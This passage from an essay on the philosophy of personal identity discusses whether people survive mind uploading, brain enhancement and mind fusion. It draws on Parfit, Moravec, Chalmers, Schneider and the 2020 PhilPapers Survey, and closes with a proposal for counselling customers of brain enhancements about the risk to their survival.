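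Her warning applies even to people who accept the psychological theory. On that theory, they survive only if their memories and character continue, and an enhancement may be designed to alter those. Moravec expected an upload to begin by rewriting its capacity for boredom, because a mind running a thousand times faster would find everything slow. It would then enlarge its memory and exchange knowledge with others. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". His own theory implies that a person who has lost most of the original pattern has mostly ceased to exist.

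The usual reply is that ordinary growth does this to everybody. A woman of fifty remembers little of being five and shares few of the child's beliefs, abilities or wishes. Nobody thinks that the child died. Suppose that she kept 90% of her memories and traits from each year to the next, and that the losses fell evenly. After 30 years she would have kept

$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$$

of what she began with, although no two neighbouring years differed by more than a tenth. On the psychological theory, this overlapping chain makes her one person.

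For each link to be strong enough, Parfit said, the number of direct psychological connections over any day must be at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. An enhancement that worked over decades could easily meet that standard. One that gave someone a new character overnight would not, even if the same change would have been harmless over thirty years. The comparison with a child's growth is therefore a good defence of slow enhancement on the psychological theory, but it does not answer the brain-based theory, because a growing child keeps a living brain.

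### When the brain does 1% of the thinking

Kurzweil's merger would add to the brain instead of replacing it. If a connected machine began with the same capacity as the brain and doubled it every 16 months, the brain's share of the thinking would fall to 1% in a little under nine years, even though the brain would be doing as much thinking as ever.

Chalmers's surgeons would also reduce the brain's share to 1% after 99 months, but by removing the rest of the brain. On the brain-based theory, the person left with a scrap of brain tissue has probably died, while the person with a whole brain and a very large attachment is alive. Turner and Schneider therefore advise people who take this theory seriously to supplement their brains rather than replace any part of them. They add that a radical enough supplement might still end the person, depending on what a person essentially is.

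If the biological view of consciousness is true, a merged person would be aware of only the small part of their thinking that reached the brain. The rest, 99 times as much as the brain's own thinking, would resemble the unconscious processing that lets us catch a ball or recognise a face. Such a person might prove a theorem and experience only the answer arriving. If Chalmers is right, the machine's share could be conscious too, provided it was organised in the right way. But his argument supports this only for a copy of a brain, and an attached AI might have a completely different design.

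The theories disagree most about what happens when the biological brain dies. On the psychological theory, the merged person survives something like a minor stroke, because most of their memories, habits and plans are in the machine. On the brain-based theory, the person is dead, even though the machine, which makes up the other 99% of the merged mind, keeps running under their name. Moravec welcomed a version of this transition from brain to machine. He imagined a computer connected between the two halves of the brain, which would learn from the signals passing between them, begin to add its own, and take over as the tissue failed. A person who meant only to add to their brain might therefore replace it without ever deciding to.

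### Joined minds

Moravec thought that people would eventually merge their memories and that larger, communal egos would replace separate people. The logic of copying also applies in reverse, so if two people fuse completely into one, the resulting person cannot be identical to both, since they were never identical to each other. For Parfit, this would not settle whether fusion was bad, because each of them might still have considerable psychological continuity with the result. How much would depend on whose memories and aims remained where the two conflicted.

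The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm debated in 2021 whether people should use technology to merge minds. Danaher defended the idea and Nyholm was more sceptical. Nyholm set the engineering aside and suggested that fusing minds might be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that people cannot rationally evaluate until they have had it. Becoming a parent is also such an experience, and people often reasonably choose it. But a new parent can say afterwards whether it was worth it, whereas the two people who chose a complete fusion may no longer exist.

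### What philosophers think, and what an experiment could show

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. About 54% accepted or leaned towards death and about 27% towards survival. Others answered, for example, that the question was unclear or that there was no fact of the matter. The split was closer for a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, with about 40% for death and 35% for survival. Both procedures replace the original with a copy, but only the emulation is non-biological. The difference in responses suggests that some philosophers reject uploading because of doubts about digital minds as well as doubts about copies.

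Schneider has proposed an experiment on consciousness that she calls the chip test. Surgeons would use silicon chips to replace brain tissue responsible for some part of conscious experience, perhaps in a patient who needed the operation anyway, and then ask the patient what had changed. If patients reported losing that part of their experience no matter how good the chips were, this would be a strong reason to avoid silicon.

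We would learn much less from a good result, because a chip that does everything the neurons did will also produce the report that nothing has changed. Chalmers considered installing his own backup circuit but saw no point, because "we know what the result will be". The chip test can therefore expose a bad chip, but it can't show that a patient with a perfect one is conscious. Neuroscientists may do better by studying ordinary brains. If they found that experience depends on some physical property that chips lack, such as the electric fields around neurons, the case for conscious uploads would be much weaker.

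Even that kind of evidence is missing for identity. Turner and Schneider point out that an upload would believe it was the original person whichever theory was true, since it would have all the same memories. Egan's jewel believed this too. Experiments could show how much of a person's memory and character had been preserved, but not whether memory and character are what make someone the same person. Parfit thought that once we knew how much had been preserved, there might be nothing further to discover.

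Public opinion on whether people survive uploading might settle without anyone learning the truth. Mandik argues that people willing to risk uploading would make many copies of themselves and could outnumber those who were more careful. Nearly all the copies would say they had survived, and anyone who had died in the process could not report otherwise.

Turner and Schneider want regulators to treat this uncertainty like a medical risk. Before buying a brain enhancement, customers would learn that philosophers disagree about whether they would survive it, much as patients in many American hospitals see a counsellor before a genetic test. Whether a customer should go ahead depends partly on how long they would otherwise live. Someone who expects another 50 years, and puts the chance of surviving an upload at 30%, would need it to offer about 167 equally good years to break even. Jake Sullivan,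 who has a fatal tumour, would be risking much less.
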